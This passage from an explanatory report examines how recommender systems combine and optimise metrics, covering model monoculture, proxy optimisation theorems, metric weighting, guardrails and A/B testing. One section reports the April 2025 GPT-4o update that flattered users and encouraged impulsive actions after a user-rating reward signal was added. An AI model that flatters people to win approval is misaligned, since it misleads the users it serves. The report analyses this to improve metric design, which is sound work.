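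Overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, and comparing only groups can miss the overlap among individuals. For example, if three firms each reject 20% of every racial group but always reject the same people, the ratio is 1 when calculated for groups, which looks normal, but 25 when calculated for individuals.

These were classification tests in which each model predicted something different about a person, whereas competing employers make the same kind of decision. The separate records also came from the same source, so the tests measured the effect of a fresh sample rather than a more varied one.

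Another experiment suggests that training on broader data may sometimes do more to prevent shared errors than training models separately. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models learned only from these photographs, while others started from CLIP, a model already trained on a much larger collection of pictures and text. The researchers expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same photographs more often, but the models trained only on the celebrity photographs did. They conjecture that the larger collection kept the CLIP models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. In tests on text, the results were closer to what they expected. Failures overlapped most when they left the shared model unchanged and trained only a final layer for each task.

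### Training models to fail on different people

Many markets have only one dataset to train on. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether an engineer can still train several models that rarely all fail the same person.

Whether more varied training data reduces bias depends on what causes the failures. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees the records. Training again with new random choices may fix a person's bad result if an unlucky choice caused it, but if the cause is a gap in the data, every model trained on that data will have the same gap.

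For the favourable case, Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that fails a given person, and let ρ (rho) limit how often the model's prediction for that person changes when the engineer keeps the random choices fixed and draws a new dataset. If q is below one half, the chance that k models from the same dataset all fail the person is at most

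(2q + √ρ)^k

for all but a fraction √ρ of the datasets that the engineer might have drawn. With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three models, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Three firms that used a single model would all fail that person 5% of the time.

However, a small ρ requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Cohen and colleagues therefore say that splitting a large dataset among the models is usually more practical. They also show that in an idealised case, where some available rule makes no errors, training two models on separate halves of the data gives a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all of it and using it twice.

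Splitting the data by group leaves each model with less to learn from, which raises variance. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in preliminary tests, where training a separate model for each protected group increased errors for both groups.

No training method can supply information about people who are missing from the data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a small group, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and 0.7% with 5,000. That improvement depends on sampling at random from the whole population. A service that trains only on its existing customers may never observe the people it has driven away, however many records it keeps.

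These results are theorems about yes-or-no predictions, and Cohen and colleagues leave ranking for future work. A recommender could apply the idea by training several models and giving each some places in the list, but the proofs do not show that this would work.

### When new data repeats an old pattern

Calling a dataset varied because it is large or comes from many countries doesn't specify what varies. The experiments above depend on different properties: how many people from each group the data includes, how much it records about each person, how well those records predict what the person wants, and how much the errors of models trained on it overlap. A dataset can improve on one of these without improving on the others. An engineer who claims that new data has reduced bias should be able to report the change in each group's error, or in the overlap between models' errors, as well as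 the number of records.

Larger datasets can also have the same historical imbalance as smaller ones. *Beyond Parity* (2017) gives the example of a course recommender. In 2010 women earned 18% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science, so ratings of computer science courses come mostly from men, and a model trained on these ratings may underestimate women's interest. Ten times as many records from the same universities would still come mostly from men.

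Training on equal numbers of men and women might not be enough either. If teachers had discouraged some women from taking programming, a balanced dataset would still show women choosing it less often. A model could predict these accurate records almost perfectly and still steer women elsewhere. Its recommendations would then influence the next enrolments, as in any recommender that learns from its own logs. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of historical bias out of their analysis, so a small gap in their measure does not rule it out. Detecting it would take different evidence, such as what students choose after trying a programming class.

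Separate datasets can also share the same historical bias. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that people need several different routes to jobs, housing and education, including decisions based on different criteria. Three employers with separate records may all learn to prefer graduates of the same few universities because those graduates got the best jobs in the past. An applicant from elsewhere would gain more from one employer that gave a practical test than from a fourth employer with similar records.

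Jain and colleagues judge such a barrier by how many people and opportunities it affects and by how strictly it controls access. An employer's automatic rejection is strict, while a film recommender usually isn't, because viewers can search for something else. But a new musician whom every large music service ranks low may have few other ways to find listeners.

### The cost of recording sex, age and race

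Checking whether a recommender serves women or older people worse requires knowing users' sex and age. Chen and colleagues left sex and ethnicity out of their models' inputs but still needed that data afterwards to compare errors across groups.

People may not want to provide this information. Detailed records can also reveal who they are, as the Netflix Prize ratings did for some customers. Age, gender and postcode help check fairness, but they make individuals easier to identify.

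Last.fm's data classed users only as male, female or unspecified, so Melchiorre and colleagues could not measure how well the recommenders served people of other genders. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer people, which would make errors harder to estimate and individuals easier to identify.

A service can reduce these drawbacks by asking a sample of volunteers for the information, storing it separately and using it only to compare errors. The service could then detect a large gap, provided the volunteers resembled other users. It would lack the information to rebalance the whole training set, but rebalancing achieved very little in the Last.fm experiment anyway.

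## Whether several measures work better than one

A service that optimizes only for clicks can serve its users badly, even if it has data from every kind of user. Adding more measures may not fix this. Facebook's engagement score combined many kinds of response but still rewarded provocative posts, probably because the signals shared a flaw. Even measures that don't share a flaw may leave out something people care about.

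### When a measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about systems that maximise a proxy covering only some of the attributes people want more of. In its example of a recommender, the full list is advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

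The theorem guarantees that, under two conditions, optimizing any such proxy far enough will make people worse off, with no limit to how much worse. First, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the attributes' benefits and costs are simply added together and each extra unit brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, an attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

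An invented example with two attributes shows how this happens. A feed has ten places on each page and fills v of them with videos and f with friends' posts, on average. The value of a page to the user is:

value = 20 − 10/v − 10/f

Each extra video or post therefore adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only videos.

| Videos, v | Friends' posts, f | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.0 |
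| 5 | 5 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 13.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.9 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −81.0 |

At first the system fills the four empty places, and the user gains. After that, every new video replaces a friend's post, and the value to the user falls faster and faster while the proxy keeps rising. If the page had to keep an average of at least two friends' posts, the user would end up at 13.8, still better off than at the start, which is why the theorem needs its second condition.

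Adding measures does not avoid the problem unless they cover everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the recommender's four attributes as the proxy, and optimising each pair eventually reduced the total value. But the theorem describes only where unlimited optimisation leads. Optimising an incomplete proxy can do good for a long time, and a company may stop optimising it before the harm begins.

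### Holding things still or changing the target

One remedy in the model is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. If the page must keep its five friends' posts, the system can only fill the empty places, and it stops at a value of 16, which in this case is the best possible page. Under the same rule, a page that started with one video and two friends' posts would rise from 5 and stop at 13.8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this rule prevents harm, but they expect it to be hard to apply because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown.

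Designers can also change the proxy at regular intervals, each time rewarding only the attributes that would currently benefit people most for the resources used. When the page has eight videos and two friends' posts, a little more space is worth about 0.16 per place for videos and 2.5 for friends' posts, so the designers should stop rewarding videos and start rewarding friends' posts.

This works if the system wastes nothing and makes only small changes to the world between reviews. If the system could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. If returns diminish smoothly, a system that changes only the most and least valuable attributes at each step reaches the best possible outcome.

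The proofs assume that designers know how much people value each attribute at each moment. A company that could measure a community's well-being that precisely would have less reason to leave it out of the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other work that suggests a less demanding precaution, which is to limit how hard a system pursues a flawed objective.

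### Four ways to use the same two measures

Suppose a video service tests three new versions of its feed, measuring watch time and the share of viewers who say they are satisfied. It can combine the two measures in several ways.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in watch time | +6% | +3% | +1% |
| Change in satisfaction | −1% | +1% | +3% |
| Weighted sum, with equal weights | 5 | 4 | 4 |
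| Watch time, if satisfaction does not fall | Rejected | 3 | 1 |
| Index fitted to long-term results | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The weighted sum favours A, and treating satisfaction as a guardrail favours B. The index in the last row favours C. It assumes that in past experiments each 1% increase in watch time raised the share of people still using the service after six months by 0.1 points, and each 1% increase in satisfaction raised it by 0.5 points. The service could also ask a group of people to weigh the separate measures along with anything else they know, and they might choose any of the three.

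All four methods use the same measurements, so better measurement would not determine which one to choose. Someone has to decide how much watch time a gain in satisfaction is worth, or which long-term result the index should predict.

### Choosing the weights in a sum

The YouTube paper *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that pursues several objectives at once. It reports that the objectives compete and that the records of user behaviour contain selection biases. Notes on the paper, titled *Zhao 2019*, divide the predictions into engagement signals, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction signals.

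If a single network made all the predictions in the same way, plentiful clicks might outweigh the rarer signs of satisfaction, but separate networks could not learn from each other's data. YouTube's engineers therefore used a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller networks whose outputs the model combines in different proportions for each objective. They also added a component that corrects for selection bias.

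Kumthekar and colleagues report "substantial improvements on recommendation quality" on the live service, which they credit to their techniques. The result is therefore evidence about how to build a ranker with several objectives. It does not show that several objectives are better than one. Someone also still has to decide how much each prediction should count.

Staff usually set such weights by hand, using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer a rule for doing it. Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom makes the better item. For each kind of response, such as a like, let g be how much stronger the predicted response is for the better item, and let σ² be the variance of the error in that prediction. The weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to:

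g / σ²

A signal that reveals value well can therefore deserve little weight if it is hard to predict. For example, if g is 0.6 for survey ratings and 0.2 for clicks, ratings separate good items from poor ones three times as well. But if the error variance is 0.12 for ratings and 0.02 for clicks, the ratios of g to error variance are 5 and 10, so clicks should get two thirds of the weight. If enough extra survey answers were collected to cut the variance for ratings to 0.03, their ratio would rise to 20 and ratings would get two thirds instead. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which was probably not true of Facebook's signals.

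Milli and colleagues also ask how easily producers can manipulate each response. In their model this makes no difference to the user. Both producers find manipulation equally hard, so they put in the same effort, and the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. The producers waste that effort, so they would benefit if the platform favoured responses that are hard to manipulate. However, the model assumes that manipulation doesn't change the value of an item. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that its ranking put pressure on his staff to make bad content, and in that case readers lose too.

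The researchers tested their formula on a Facebook dataset of about 70 million links. For each month of 2017, they ranked links with at least 100,000 views, using weights calculated from the previous month. To estimate how much people valued a link, they counted a "love" reaction as 1 and every other reaction according to its correlation with "love". They compared their formula with weights based on value alone and with the weights Facebook used at the time.

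The formula put most weight on "love" and "wow". Its top links had more total value than those chosen by either alternative, contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites. The first result partly follows from the researchers' definition of value, which was based on "love" reactions. The other two are more convincing, because fact-checkers and other experts had judged the links and sites separately.

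As with the earlier re-ranking of tweets by stated preference, the researchers calculated the new order from existing responses, and nobody used the resulting feed. If publishers had known that "wow" counted for more, they might have written headlines to provoke it.

### Targets with guardrails

Spotify judges its experiments by target metrics and guardrail metrics, as Bing did with revenue and sessions per user. But guardrails do not fix a target that has stopped tracking the goal. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes a team working on a proxy that rose by 20% while the long-term measure barely moved.

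Schultzberg uses liked songs to illustrate causal Goodhart. Spotify often wants people to keep using the service long-term, and somebody who likes a song probably intends to hear it again. If engineers improve the recommendations, likes go up because the music is better. If they enlarge the "like" button or make it pulse, likes also go up, but listeners have found no better music and may even return to a library cluttered with songs they don't love. Both changes would look like successes in an A/B test that counted likes.

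Schultzberg advises teams to design for the long-term goal and use likes only to check their work. Watching several dissimilar proxies also helps, because a trick that raises one is unlikely to raise them all. For major changes, Spotify often gives the new version to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old one for several weeks. It can then compare what share of each group is still using the service after, say, six weeks.

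Combining proxies into a forecast of each user's lifetime value can hide a misleading rise in one of them. If the forecast depends heavily on liked songs, a bigger like button raises the forecast too, and a team may wrongly believe its users have become more valuable. Schultzberg suggests tracking the proxies separately and being suspicious if only one rises.

Guardrails can also let harm build up. If a company allows each change to lower satisfaction by up to 0.2%, 20 changes that each lower it by 0.1% will all pass, and together they will lower it by about 2%. Teams may even aim for the limit. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) cites a concern that requiring airlines to log their crews' duty hours, which are capped, gave airlines a reason to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

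### Fitting an index to past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can learn from them which short-term measures predict long-term results. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind did this with 307 tests of a large recommender, fitting a weighted combination of three short-term measures.

Tripuraneni and colleagues first used a statistical model to separate the real effects from random error. In any one test, chance may put slightly more active people in one group, which raises both the short-term measures and the long-term one. For many of the short-term measures, this random error had a correlation of about 0.6 with the random error in the long-term measure. A team that relied on the raw figures would therefore think its proxies were better than they are.

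They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its observed effect in a new test and the true long-term effect:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term measure. The noise is the variance of the random error in the new test, and the signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from one test to another. The noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

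In this invented example, the ratio of noise to signal in the small test is 15 for days of use and 1.25 for clicks.

| Proxy | r | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Clicks | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Clicks are a better guide than days of use in the small test, even though they are less closely related to the goal, but days of use are better in the large test. A company that uses the same weights for all its experiments will therefore get the balance wrong in some of them. The formula also gives less weight to measures that duplicate each other.

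To test the method, the researchers fitted the index on some of the 307 experiments and tried it on the rest.

| Measure | Share of tests with a clear result | Agreement with the long-term measure | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New index | 18.1% | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Index from an earlier method | 18.2% | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| First measure alone | 6.2% | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Second measure alone | 36.8% | 0.222 | 0.258 |
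| Third measure alone | 16.6% | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The agreement score rises when a clear result matches the long-term measure and falls when one contradicts it. The first measure agreed well but rarely gave a clear result, while the second gave many clear results that matched less often. The index balanced the two. The third measure had seemed reasonable to experts but added nothing to a mixture of the others.

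This is direct evidence that several measures can work better than one, but the gain is modest. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as they roughly did here, a quality of 0.302 means that the index moves in the same direction as the true long-term effect in about 60% of tests. The best single measure would manage about 58%, and a coin toss 50%. (The chances are better when a result is large enough to be clear.)

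The method also assumes that new experiments resemble old ones, which may stop being true once engineers know what the index contains. If likes rose in past tests because the music was better, the fitted weight on likes can't be used to judge a test where likes rose because the like button was made larger.

### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

An index can predict results only as far ahead as the experiments used to fit it measured them, and people may take a long time to change their habits. For example, when Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, their usage fell at first and then gradually recovered, according to Smart Interface Design Patterns. In a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Meta's data scientists wrote that they kept the experiment running for a year, and that by the end people with fewer notifications were more satisfied and used Facebook more.

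A team with a guardrail on usage would have stopped this test in its first weeks. Facebook's data scientists continued it because they suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually lead to greater use. Measuring satisfaction was valuable because it gave them a reason to doubt the usage measure.

Usage caught up with satisfaction in one case, which does not show that it always will. But the case is a reason for caution about shorter experiments, such as the six-week one in which people who saw fewer toxic posts used Facebook less.

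Instagram reduced its notifications by improving a single measure. It had been choosing them with a model that predicted clicks, and such a model favours people who use the app all the time.

| | Daily user | Occasional user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking the notification | 40% | 12% |
| Chance of opening the app with a notification | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of opening the app without one | 94% | 8% |
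| Difference the notification makes | 1 point | 12 points |

Meta (2022) reports that Instagram stopped selecting notifications by predicted clicks and began selecting them by their effect on user activity. It then sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. Clicks had been the wrong measure, and Instagram fixed the problem by replacing that measure rather than adding a second one.

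### Leaving the measures separate

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using a varied set of measures without combining them into one score. They would add qualitative accounts, such as interviews, because designers cannot predict everything that users will experience. They also want the people most affected by a system to help develop the measures.

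Their paper gives a good example of what a second source can reveal. In the 2000s, England's health service set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, and some hospitals met it by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. A second measure from the hospitals' own records might not have revealed this gap.

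A recommender needs a single score for each item, so this advice cannot apply to it literally, but people can follow the advice when they choose the weights or decide whether to launch a new version.

Manheim is more willing to combine measures, and suggests ways to make them harder to exploit:

- Before adopting a measure, designers can imagine how they would game it themselves, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming".
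- They can keep the measure secret, although people tend to work it out over time and may trust the system less.
- They can set a standard to reach instead of rewarding every further increase, although people may then stop trying once they reach it.
- They can use human judgement, which takes time and can reward people who flatter the judges.
- They can set dates for reviewing the measures, or stop measuring if the incentives do more harm than good.

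Manheim also suggests choosing weights at random. For example, a publisher may have the resources to provoke either replies or shares, but not both. If it knows that replies earn 10 points and shares earn none, it will provoke replies and earn 10. If the platform instead tosses a coin afterwards to decide which response earns the 10 points, the publisher will earn only 5 on average. The disadvantage is that honest publishers' scores also depend on the coin toss, which they may reasonably call unfair.

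These recommendations draw on examples from medicine, education and business. Neither paper tests its advice in an experiment, so a useful comparison is a case where a company had many measures and still made a bad decision.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

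OpenAI trains its chat models by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring responses more likely. Combining these signals resembles ranking posts by a weighted sum of several measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

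A small calculation shows how an extra signal can do this.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users' ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sum, with equal weights | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The honest answer wins on the primary signal alone. The flattering one overtakes it as soon as users' ratings have more than half the weight of the primary signal. (The figures are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

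OpenAI also had several ways to catch the problem before release. Results from its standard tests of mathematics, coding, general usefulness and other subjects mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable figures, despite the testers' doubts.

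The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two responses people prefer, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well on all of these. The company had many measures, but the ones that came from users shared this flaw, so adding more of them would not have helped.

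Thomas and Uminsky's advice to use qualitative accounts would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on those accounts. Their advice to involve the people affected looks weaker here, because users took part and apparently enjoyed being flattered. OpenAI might have learned more by asking users again after a few weeks, or by asking people who saw the answers but hadn't written the questions.

Manheim's pre-gaming, which means asking in advance how a metric could be gamed, fits the OpenAI case best. Anyone who asked how a model could earn a thumbs-up without being useful would soon have thought of flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time but had not yet required new versions to pass a test for it.

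The case is weaker evidence about what caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's post doesn't compare the combined update with and without the users' ratings. The ratings may therefore have been only a small part of the problem.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even if A/B tests look good. This makes the experts' judgement a guardrail, but a few people still decide how agreeable a chatbot should be. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default could not capture every preference. A single set of weights in a feed can't either, and adding another measure does not make people agree on the weights.

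### Picking the measure that looks best

Having many measures can let managers pick the ones that support the result they want. Manheim warns that the figures may then only disguise a decision they made for other reasons. For example, a manager who wants to launch a new feed can cite watch time if it went up, or satisfaction if watch time went down.

Checking more measures raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a change has no effect, and a team checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. There is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. The team can keep the overall risk below 5% by lowering the risk for each measure to 0.25%, but it will then miss more real effects.

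Using many guardrail metrics can block harmless launches. If a team has 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and any one can block a launch, about 64% of harmless changes would be stopped. Managers would soon start overruling the guardrails' warnings, including warnings of real harm.

A team can reduce both risks by writing down, before the test, which measures will decide the launch and how much of a fall in each it will accept. This conflicts with another of Manheim's suggestions, choosing the measure after people have acted so that they cannot game it. Manheim recognises that this gives discretion to whoever chooses, and proposes either having an uninvolved third party choose or letting the chooser only drop measures from a list fixed in advance.

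Which danger is greater depends on who is likely to cheat. Publishers cannot easily game a measure they have not seen, so a platform may have good reason to keep its ranking weights from them. When the platform judges an experiment, its own managers are more likely to cheat, so it is safer to set the decision rule before the experiment starts. A surprising result on another measure can still justify a second test, with that measure named in advance.
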